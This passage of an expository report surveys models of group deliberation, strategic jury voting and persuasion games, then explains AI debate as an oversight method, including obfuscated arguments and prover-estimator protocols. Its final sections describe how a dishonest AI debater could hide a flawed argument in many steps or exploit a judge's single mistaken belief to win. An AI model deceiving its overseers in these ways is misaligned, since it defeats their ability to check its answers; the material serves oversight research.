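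A popular leader is enough to break this condition. Suppose each follower gives half the weight to her own estimate and half to the leader's, while the leader gives half to his own and spreads the rest evenly over the followers. The leader's influence is then 1/2, whatever the size of the group. If he starts out 100 pounds too high and the followers are right on average, the consensus is 50 pounds too high. When the opening estimates are independent and equally reliable, the consensus is as accurate as the average of 1/Σsᵢ² of them, where sᵢ is person i's influence. For this group, that number is always below four. Although the leader listens to everyone and means well, the group would do better to average its estimates before he speaks.

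Kong and Schoenebeck point out that people who average in this way ignore the links between their neighbours' opinions. If they hear a rumour from three friends, they treat it as three separate reports, even if all three friends heard it from the same person.

### When fewer links help

In these models people's evidence is fixed from the start, but scientists and doctors keep gathering more, and what they believe affects what they test. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated such a community in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Its members choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. Each member uses the method she currently thinks is better, sees how it performs and shares the results with her neighbours in a network. In some conditions, communities with fewer links were more likely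 to settle on the better method, but they took longer to do so.

A hypothetical medical example shows why. Ten doctors with no initial preference each try a new treatment on ten patients. The new treatment cures 51% of patients, and the old one cures 50%. Each doctor has about a 35% chance of seeing fewer than five cures and abandoning the new treatment. If all ten share their results, there is about a 38% chance that they see fewer than fifty cures in a hundred and all abandon it, leaving nobody to gather the data that would correct the mistake. If they don't share results, it is almost impossible for all ten to be discouraged. If a few of the doctors are in contact, those who continue can later persuade those who gave up to try the treatment again.

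Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that reducing communication helps only when learning is hard, because the community is small, the trials are few or the methods are nearly equal. In the medical example, if the new treatment cured 60% of patients, the chance of fewer than fifty cures in a hundred would be below 2%, so sharing everything would do little harm. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice. The more useful lesson from Zollman's model is that somebody should keep testing an option after most people have abandoned it, and a funding agency can arrange that without restricting what anyone reads.

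Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall changed one assumption of this kind of model in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). Their scientists still want the truth and report honestly, but the more someone's beliefs differ from their own, the less they trust that person's evidence, and beyond a certain difference they learn nothing from it. The community can then split permanently. One camp uses the better method and keeps gathering evidence for it, while the other has stopped testing it and doesn't trust the people who still do. This is polarisation between two camps, not the group polarisation described earlier.

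This kind of distrust isn't obviously foolish, since a colleague who seems wrong about one thing may well run careless experiments. But in the model, it makes people discount the evidence that would correct them, so more data from the better-informed camp doesn't help.

### When only dissenters speak

In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) model a group whose members all want the right decision but must spend time and effort to explain their evidence. Each piece of evidence supports one of two options, and all pieces are equally reliable. Members know how the others would vote, but not why. Those who agree with the current majority have no reason to make that effort, so only dissenters speak, and they disclose only evidence for the view they hold at the time. Members may change their minds as they listen. Discussion ends when nobody has both a reason to speak and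 something left to say.

Under these rules, the A/B group from the start of the report never starts a discussion. Each member knows three merits of B but only two of A, so nobody dissents and nobody speaks. Now suppose the group has a fourth member who knows the same three merits of B and four further merits of A, and therefore favours A. When she mentions one of those four, the others count three merits on each side and become undecided, leaving her vote for A as the only one. The undecided members know no merits of B that are new to the group, so the discussion ends. The group has reached the pooled-information answer after hearing one of the ten merits that its members held privately.

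Ding and Pivato prove that discussion always reaches the answer supported by the group's pooled information if one dissenter speaks at a time, discloses one piece of evidence, and lets everyone reconsider before the next person speaks. The proof assumes that no two members hold the same private evidence and that at least one member's private evidence is evenly balanced. It also assumes that the evidence everyone shares at the start is balanced or that someone disagrees with it, a condition the A/B group does not meet.

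If all the dissenters speak before anyone reconsiders, the guarantee covers only groups in which at most four members hold evidence that leans one way, and even then it needs further assumptions. Suppose eleven jurors each hold one piece of evidence, six for conviction and five for acquittal. A vote before discussion would convict, which is the verdict that the combined evidence supports. But if the five dissenters all present their evidence at once, each of the other six weighs five pieces for acquittal against her own one for conviction. All six change their minds and, since everyone now agrees, never present their own evidence. The jury acquits unanimously. If the jurors speak one at a time, a juror who favors conviction answers each piece for acquittal with her own evidence, and after five such exchanges the sixth piece for conviction decides the case. A chair can apply this result by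 calling on one dissenter at a time and taking a new straw vote after each contribution.

### Sharing and absorbing

In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) model how well evidence spreads among group members, leaving motives aside. Each piece of evidence comes from a source, such as a witness report or a legal argument. A member who has a source manages to share it with some probability, and each listener absorbs it with some probability. Members then add up the evidence they have and vote.

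They identify three ways in which a vote can misuse a group's evidence. It can count the same evidence many times because many members hold it, it gives well-informed members no more votes than ill-informed ones, and it fails to use evidence that is informative only in combination if no member holds all of it. The two coins are an extreme case of the third problem. Discussion reliably reduces that problem, because members never lose evidence by listening.

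Even a perfect discussion is limited by the evidence that exists. If there are only five sources, each of the quality assumed in one of the paper's examples, someone who had all five would be right 87% of the time. Without discussion, a majority is guaranteed to approach that limit as the group grows if each member has each source with a probability above about 0.87, because a member is then more likely than not to have all five. Discussion gives people a second chance to get a source. If they start with each source only 20% of the time but absorb 85% of what they hear, they miss a shared source with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. They therefore have it with probability 0.88, which is high enough for a large group to approach the limit, provided that new members keep contributing.

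Discussion can still make the majority less accurate. Suppose four members of a committee each know a different argument for A and a fifth knows three arguments for B, all seven equally strong. The arguments favour A by four to three, and a vote before discussion chooses A by four to one. If only the fifth member speaks and the others accept her arguments, they each weigh one argument for A against three for B, and the committee unanimously chooses B. If everyone had spoken, it would have chosen A.

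Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated groups of nine, averaging over a million runs for each setting, and found four situations in which discussion can lower the majority's accuracy by making some evidence count too much. The first is the one in this example, where people share little but absorb a lot. In the second, some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and in the third, some is much easier to absorb. In the fourth, every member starts with different evidence, so a vote without discussion already gives each piece equal weight.

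Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend discussion that is "participatory", meaning that everyone contributes a substantial share of what they know, and "neutral", meaning that no evidence gains an advantage from being easy to explain or grasp. The published version, *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2025), repeats their view that people need not contribute equally. They base the recommendation on simulations and present it as a conjecture.

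If the A/B group followed this advice, its members would mention A's merits even though they all favoured B, and would discover their mistake. But in Ding and Pivato's model, they would have no reason to make the effort. A chair could deal with this by asking each member for facts nobody has mentioned yet before asking what anyone prefers.

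## Theory: speakers who choose what to reveal

In the last section's models, people never misreport what they know. But someone who expects others to act on her words or her vote may get a better result by hiding evidence or voting against it. Economists analyse such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

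### Voting against one's own evidence

Condorcet assumed that each juror votes as her own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a juror who wants only a correct verdict may have good reason not to. Her vote matters only when it changes the verdict, so she should consider what is likely to be true in that case. If conviction requires unanimity, that happens only when every other juror votes to convict, which means the others probably have evidence of guilt.

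Suppose eleven jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely and regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Each then forms a private impression that is right two times in three. Suppose one juror has an impression of innocence, and the other ten vote honestly and all vote to convict. Those ten must all have impressions of guilt. Her impression cancels one of theirs, and the remaining nine make the odds of guilt 512 to 1, so she should vote to convict.

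If everyone reasoned like this, a vote to convict would carry no information, and each juror would again have reason to follow her own impression. In equilibrium, jurors with an impression of guilt always vote to convict, and those with an impression of innocence do so 81% of the time. Ten votes to convict then put the odds of guilt at only 2 to 1. Those odds exactly offset an impression of innocence, so a juror with that impression does equally well with either vote.

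| Eleven jurors, no discussion | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | about 1 in 177,000 | 99% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 23% | 51% |
| Simple majority | 12% | 12% |

Under majority rule, the problem doesn't arise in this example. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other ten jurors split five to five. An even split is no evidence either way, so each juror can follow her own impression.

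In this example, a unanimous jury of three convicts 16% of innocent defendants, and the rate approaches 25% as the jury grows. Unanimity still protects the innocent better than majority rule when the jury is very small, because a three-person jury deciding by majority would convict 26% of them. The figures also depend on what the jurors count as reasonable doubt. If they wanted to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting, a very large unanimous jury would convict only 0.3% of innocent defendants, but it would acquit 94% of guilty ones. Under majority rule, a very large jury would make almost no mistakes of either kind.

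Some people do vote this way in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) gave groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well, because wrongful convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule.

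### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk before they vote. If the eleven jurors took an honest straw poll first, everyone would know all eleven impressions. They would all want the verdict that most impressions supported, so none would gain by misreporting her own or voting against that verdict. The jury would then give the pooled-information answer and err 12% of the time in each direction.

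Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) turned this objection into a formal reply. He found that, under general conditions, honest voting is an equilibrium if jurors can communicate or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial. In such an equilibrium, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. The possibility of a mistrial matters because it means a lone vote for acquittal no longer frees the defendant.

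Gerardi and Yariv, in *Deliberative Voting* (2007), showed that if people can talk freely before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. If all the members plan to vote the same way, no single vote can change the outcome under any of these rules, so nobody has a reason to abandon the plan. The same reasoning holds for a foolish plan, such as acquitting every defendant, so the finding describes what a group could achieve without predicting that it will.

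These replies work best when jurors share the same aims. Suppose that conviction requires unanimity, and that three jurors have impressions as reliable as before. Ann and Cat would convict if guilt were more likely than not, but Ben wants to be 80% sure. Two impressions of guilt and one of innocence make guilt 67% likely, and three impressions of guilt make it 89% likely. If Ann has an impression of innocence, her report can affect the verdict only when the other two have impressions of guilt. Guilt is then 67% likely, which is enough for her but not for Ben. She can persuade him to convict by claiming an impression of guilt. But Ben knows she has a reason to lie, so he may ignore whatever she reports.

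Ann can lie safely under unanimity because she can still block a conviction if the others' reports favour innocence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) proved in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that, in a general setting, jurors will share everything under unanimity only if it is common knowledge that they would all want the same verdict on the same evidence. Whenever full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is possible under any other rule, and majority rule sometimes allows it when unanimity does not. Feddersen had already told Chen (2002), in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

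Unanimity has an advantage when a committee must also decide how long to keep looking for evidence. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee whose members vote at each stage either for one of two options or to continue. The closer the rule is to unanimity, the longer they deliberate and the more accurate their decisions are. Impatient members can end the search early more easily under majority rule because they need fewer allies.

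Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested whether discussion removes the differences between voting rules. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups whose members' interests ranged from identical to conflicting. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient under all three rules. People addressed their messages to the whole group and generally reported their private information truthfully.

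The participants were more open than the theory predicts for people in Ann's position. This is encouraging, but they only had to report a single private signal, which is much easier than explaining a complicated body of evidence, and talking was free. When later experiments made communication costly, the differences between voting rules reappeared.

### Evidence that a speaker can show or hide

Unlike jurors, advocates want the same answer whether it is right or wrong, so their bare assertions are weak evidence. They can often prove what they say with a document or a measurement, but even a speaker who cannot lie can choose what to leave out. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the examples of an academic who would never invent results but reports them selectively, and a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis.

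A sceptical listener can sometimes defeat such selection. Suppose a seller has an inspector's report that gives his product one to five stars, with each rating equally likely. He can show or withhold the report but cannot alter it. Buyers know he has it and pay according to the number of stars they expect.

If every seller withheld his report, buyers would expect three stars on average. Sellers with four or five stars would therefore show their reports. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller has one, two or three stars, and would expect two on average, so sellers with three stars would show their reports too. Buyers would now expect an average of 1.5 stars from silent sellers, so sellers with two stars would also gain by showing their reports. Only sellers with one star have nothing to gain, and buyers correctly infer that a silent seller has one star.

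Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when this reasoning works. They found that a decision-maker who understands the speaker's motives and knows which facts are relevant may learn everything from just one interested party. A buyer can apply this by asking for the report and assuming the worst if the seller refuses.

An unsophisticated buyer infers nothing from silence. He expects three stars until someone shows him a report, so a seller whose report gives two stars says nothing and is overpaid. A rival who has a copy of the same report and profits when buyers expect less would prevent this. The seller shows the report if it gives more than three stars, and the rival shows it if it gives fewer. If neither shows it, the report gives three stars and the buyer's guess is correct.

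Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the facts when the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Competition does help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as the seller's and the rival's are. But two makers of the same type of drug, though they compete for customers, both want to avoid publicising a side effect that their products share, so an unsuspecting patient learns no more about it from the two companies than from one.

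Even a sophisticated listener has trouble if he doesn't know what evidence a speaker holds. Suppose the inspector visits only half the sellers, and a seller without a report cannot prove that he has none. In equilibrium, sellers with one or two stars withhold their reports and pass for sellers who were never visited. Buyers expect about 2.6 stars from anyone who is silent, so they overrate sellers who are hiding a bad report and slightly underrate those who have none, who average three. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), Shin found similar behaviour in a dispute over a sum of money between two parties who may or may not have received each piece of evidence. In the equilibrium he described, each party reported only the evidence that favoured its own side.

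The cost of evidence causes two further problems. If showing the report costs the seller more than an extra star is worth to him, he won't show a two-star report even to buyers who take silence to mean one star. Evidence also costs money to gather, and a speaker whose listener forces him to reveal everything may have no reason to gather it. A fair test is as likely to lower the buyers' estimate as to raise it by the same amount, so a seller who must publish the result gains nothing on average by paying for the test, though he may pay for it if he can hide a bad result.

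Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily solve this. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that a second expert can reduce the first one's incentive to investigate, even if the two have opposite biases. When an expert reports nothing, the listener suspects the expert is hiding something. Evidence from another expert partly corrects that suspicion, so the first expert loses less by not investigating. The listener may therefore do better with one biased expert than with two.

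If nobody can check claims, the argument from silence fails completely, because every seller claims five stars. But even limited checking can help a lot. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a listener can sometimes believe one party by default if the opponent can refute a false claim. Courts use cross-examination to expose false claims, but it can also make an honest witness look like a liar. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) weighed this error against failing to catch a liar, and found that cross-examination may or may not lead to better decisions.

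### Two advocates or one investigator

A decision-maker could listen to advocates, who conceal unfavourable evidence, or appoint a neutral investigator who reports everything, as courts in some countries do. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Shin argued that using a neutral investigator can be worse, even if the arbitrator who investigates is as well informed as the two parties are on average. His reason was that an arbitrator facing two parties can choose which of them must prove their case.

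Suppose a claimant and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right, and a document would settle the matter. An investigator finds it 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, so her verdict is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the claimant finds the document 90% of the time and the defendant 30% of the time, independently, and that each shows it only if it helps. An arbitrator should then rule for the defendant unless the claimant produces the document. A claimant who is in the right usually can, so one who shows nothing is probably in the wrong. Verdicts are right 95% of the time, close to the 96.5% possible if both parties always showed what they found.

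The advantage comes from the difference in the two parties' chances of finding the document. If each found it 60% of the time, an arbitrator would learn nothing when both stayed silent, and verdicts would be right 80% of the time, as with the single investigator. Two independent investigators with the same 60% chance who reported honestly would be right 92% of the time. So the case for advocates also depends on whether an employer can get investigators to work hard.

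In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that it may be easier to motivate two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose a government can spend its transport budget on railways, on roads, or half on each. One investigation has a 50% chance of finding strong evidence for railways, and a separate one has the same chance of finding strong evidence for roads. If the government has evidence for only one option, it will spend the whole budget on that option. If it has evidence for both or neither, it will split the money. It cannot observe how hard the investigators work, and can pay them only according to the decision it makes.

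Suppose a decision-maker offers a neutral investigator a bonus whenever it backs one side rather than splitting the decision. If she conducts one investigation, she has a 50% chance of the bonus. If she conducts both, her chance is still 50%, because she may find evidence for both sides, which leads to a split. The second investigation adds work but no expected pay. A bonus for a split decision would be worse, since she could earn it every time by doing nothing. No combination of bonuses would persuade her to conduct both investigations.

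Two advocates are easier to motivate with pay. The government promises each a bonus if it decides in favor of their side. An advocate who does no work never gets the bonus, and one who investigates gets it a quarter of the time, when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails. A bonus slightly larger than four times the cost of an investigation therefore motivates both advocates, and on average the government pays them little more than the work costs. Neither advocate would volunteer evidence for the other side, but this doesn't matter because each can find evidence only for their own side.

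As Kartik and colleagues note, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the decision-maker can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Their argument is also weaker if investigators care about being right or about a reputation for thoroughness, since a scientist who wants to know the answer, for example, will look at both sides without a bonus.

### When the listener can hear only two arguments

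Advocates rarely have time to make every point they can prove. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener should judge a debate if he can hear only two arguments. In their model, five issues matter equally. Each issue favours either debater 1 or debater 2, independently of the others, and the listener wants to choose the side favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which side each issue favours. They can raise only issues that favour their own side, so they cannot lie or concede a point.

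Each of the five issues favors one side or the other, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule for judging the debate is better if it produces fewer mistakes across these cases. A case in which the wrong side wins half the time counts as half a mistake. Without any debate, the listener would get 16 cases wrong.

If only debater 1 speaks, a rule that lets him win by raising any two issues in his favour gives him the win in all ten cases where exactly two issues favour him, though he should lose them. A better rule puts issues 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and lets him win only if he raises two from the same group. If three or more issues favour him, at least two must be in the same group, so he never loses a debate that he should win. He wins wrongly only in the four cases where exactly two issues favour him and both are in the same group. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that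 no rule for a single speaker does better.

If the debaters each raise one issue at the same time, the best possible rule leads to five mistakes. Adding an opponent in this way makes the debate slightly less accurate, because neither debater can respond to the other's choice.

If debater 2 speaks second, the best rules make only three mistakes. One of them gives debater 2 the win only for particular replies.

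| Debater 1 raises | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Issue 1 | Issue 2 |
| Issue 2 | Issue 3 or 5 |
| Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
| Issue 4 | Issue 2 or 5 |
| Issue 5 | Issue 1 or 4 |

Suppose debater 1 raises issue 1 and debater 2 replies with issue 3. Each has shown that one issue favours their side, and every issue has the same weight, yet debater 1 wins. Debater 2 knew that she could win only by replying with issue 2, so by not raising it she in effect admits that it favours debater 1. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the listener now thinks it 75% likely that debater 1 should win. If debater 2 had replied with issue 2, the listener would have thought it 20% likely.

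The order of the arguments matters too. If debater 1 raises issue 3 and debater 2 replies with issue 1, debater 1 wins again, although the listener has heard about the same two issues with the sides reversed. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule has a pair of issues like this, where neither is a winning reply to the other. A judge who only counts points, or weighs each argument on its own, ignores the information in a debater's choice of reply.

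This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. Debater 1 wins when he should lose if only issues 1 and 2 favour him, or only issues 3 and 4, because he can raise an issue to which his opponent has no accepted reply. He loses when he should win if issues 1, 3 and 5 favour him, because she can answer whichever of them he raises.

People seem to have some sense of this logic. If a speaker skips the nearest example, the audience will wonder why. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate over which of two television channels was better. An opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. In another question, an opponent showed that education had declined in Bangkok, and 38 students chose among four capitals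 where it had improved. Half chose Manila, the nearest, and no other city got more than 21%.

But the three-mistake rule would be hard to use in practice, because both debaters must know it in advance and it has no pattern that is easy to describe. Glazer and Rubinstein considered a simpler rule that requires debater 2 to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. That rule leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to give two examples from the same region leads to only four. The benefit of hearing a reply therefore depends on having the right rule for judging it.

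All these mistakes disappear if debaters can do more than raise points in their own favour. Suppose debater 1 must name three issues that he says favour him, and debater 2 wins if she can prove that one of them does not. If three issues do favour him, he names them and she cannot refute any. If fewer do, at least one of the three he names does not favour him, and she can prove it. The listener hears one claim and at most one proof, and always reaches the right answer. The challenge to name a fourth merit of B, in the A/B debate at the start of the report, works the same way.

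Glazer and Rubinstein also found a rule that produces no mistakes and lets debater 1 concede an issue instead of claiming one. There are ten ways to choose three issues out of five, and debater 1 has ten opening moves, since he can claim or concede any of the five. Each move can therefore stand for a different set of three issues that he says favour him, and debater 2 wins if she proves that one of the three favours her. Both rules rely on an opponent who can find a false claim and disprove it in a single step. AI debate, as a contest of advocates, requires the same of its debaters.

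## Theory: a judge who hears two AI debaters

Under Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free rules, a listener can settle five issues by checking one. AI debate applies the same idea to questions with millions of parts, with two AI systems arguing for their answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the system that said "the most useful true thing". The debate is a zero-sum game, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

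Developers would hold these debates during training, and afterwards a system could answer without an opponent. The plan depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this claim is true, false answers tend to lose and training should favour true ones. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and not in others. It fails when neither side can show the judge the relevant fact. For example, debating how a coin landed doesn't help the judge if the coin stays covered.

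### Settling a large claim by checking one leaf

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, the defender, claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The other debater, the challenger, asks for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. The challenger picks a false count, and the defender splits that range in turn.

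| Range in dispute | True count | Defender's count | Defender's split | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks four sums and one number. The defender loses because 15 is 3 times 5 and so is not prime. The possible splits form a tree, with the original claim at the root and the single numbers as leaves. The debate follows one path from the root to a leaf, which for the primes up to a billion would take only about thirty splits. A defender who gives the true count can answer truthfully at every split, and then the challenger never finds a false leaf.

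Debates in words can work the same way. Suppose one system writes a long computer program and another claims that one of its functions gives a wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, and a judge can look that up without understanding the program.

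Irving and colleagues analyze such debates using computational complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. They assume a judge whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If an adviser proposes solutions, this judge can settle any question whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If the adviser has an opponent and the number of turns can grow with the question's length, the judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and they include how to play a turn-limited game of Go perfectly. The proof assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates before human judges.

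The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of about a million simple logical operations can answer a question. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that operation, then three more for its result and inputs. A circuit a million times larger would add only 20 bits. The paper proves that for every question in a close relative of PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Like the original theorem, this one assumes all-powerful debaters.

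In practice, an opponent might help mainly by stopping the other system from exploiting the judge's quirks, rather than by revealing the answer through the route that the theorem describes. Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate in which two systems competed to convince a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% when they were chosen at random. A follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compared debate with consultancy. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the systems became more capable, while debate did not. However, debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own verdicts on many random selections of pixels.

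### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that real challengers often don't know which part of an argument is false, whereas the challenger in the prime-counting debate always knew which half contained the false count. They ran debates on physics questions with people as both debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the system when it made a statement and let the opponent ask the copy what the statement meant.

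They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into so many steps that neither side can find the flaw efficiently. Their simplest example uses the product of two enormous secret primes. A fast test shows that this number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into a million ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. At most two of these assertions are false. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but a challenger who picks an assertion at random has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of picking a false one.

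Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics arguments were harder to expose. A debater builds one by picking a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about as likely true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains false steps, but even the debater doesn't know where they are, so cross-examination cannot reveal them.

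Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, one debater says that every step is probably right, the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or so robust that they can fail only if many of their steps are wrong. They also pointed out that long experience often makes experts justifiably confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

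### What the newer protocols guarantee

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the defender write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger then points to one wrong step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T computation, however much its opponent uses, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. This avoids obfuscation because the argument is short enough for the challenger to check every step. But a programmer defending code this way would have to document every line in enough detail to answer any objection in advance, and some arguments are too long for anyone to write out. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers methods for the same kind of computation that need only one system.

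*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the branching arguments but changed what each side must do. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The prover earns a reward only if it named the direction correctly, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

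Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the product of two secret primes is prime. The estimator runs the fast primality test and gives the claim almost no chance of being true. The prover then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a hundred ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. The estimator gives each of these claims a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it will almost certainly pick a true claim, on which the estimator was off by only one percentage point. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover now earns almost nothing, whereas under the old rules it would have won.

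The drawback is that an estimator can also cast a little doubt on every step of an honest argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn this majority, a critic must discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being flawed, the majority has at most an 8% chance of being overturned. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps has a ρ of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 100%.

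The paper proves that an honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. It also proves that for every dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average, even if the argument is unstable. The computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits must be small. A true claim that has only unstable arguments loses, which the researchers accept as the safer mistake. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

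These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator was right about 60% of the time and showed no clear improvement. Training barely changed the prover, and its subclaims were often unrelated to the claim they were meant to support.

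Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but the limits they report don't support that conclusion. Most of their models had about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest had eight billion. The trees were shallow, and no test included a deliberately obfuscated argument. They also say that the results don't refute the theory. The theorems describe debaters that can split a claim into relevant parts, so they don't apply to a system that can't yet do this.

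Prover-estimator debate could also be difficult to train with larger models, because the estimator's winning strategy depends on which prover it faces, so it must keep adapting as the prover learns. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes this dependence. The defender splits a claim into subclaims, and the challenger can either dispute one of them or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. If the challenger shows this, the defender loses at once.

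Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so a challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't. If each paper's status depends on 99 further items, and each of those on 99 more, the challenger has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false item at the lowest level. Repeating the debate 300 times exposes the defender about 99% of the time, whereas checking every item at that level would take about 970,000 judgments. If the defender had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, the challenger could win by pointing out that a single bad paper would reverse the result.

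Honesty is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question instead of an average over many. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, though they have not tested it. They also prove that no other protocol can need substantially fewer steps if it treats human judgment as a black box, obtaining answers without relying on any assumption about how they are related. This makes precise what Barnes and Christiano meant by a robust argument. It also excludes counting primes, where one wrong number makes the total wrong. Future protocols will need to rely on some assumption about how people judge if they are to handle more questions.

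### When the judge is wrong about a leaf

All these guarantees measure a debate's outcome against the answer the judge would reach by checking every leaf. They don't ensure that the judge is right about the leaves, and a few mistakes can do far more damage in a debate than in a jury.

Suppose a judge can tell whether any number up to 100 is prime, except 91, which she thinks is prime although it is 7 times 13. The defender correctly says that there are 25 primes. A dishonest challenger disputes the count for whichever half of the range contains 91, and keeps doing so until only 91 is left. The judge would rule for the challenger in every such debate, although she is right about 99 of the 100 numbers. A dishonest defender could exploit the same mistake by claiming 26 primes and counting 91 as one of them.

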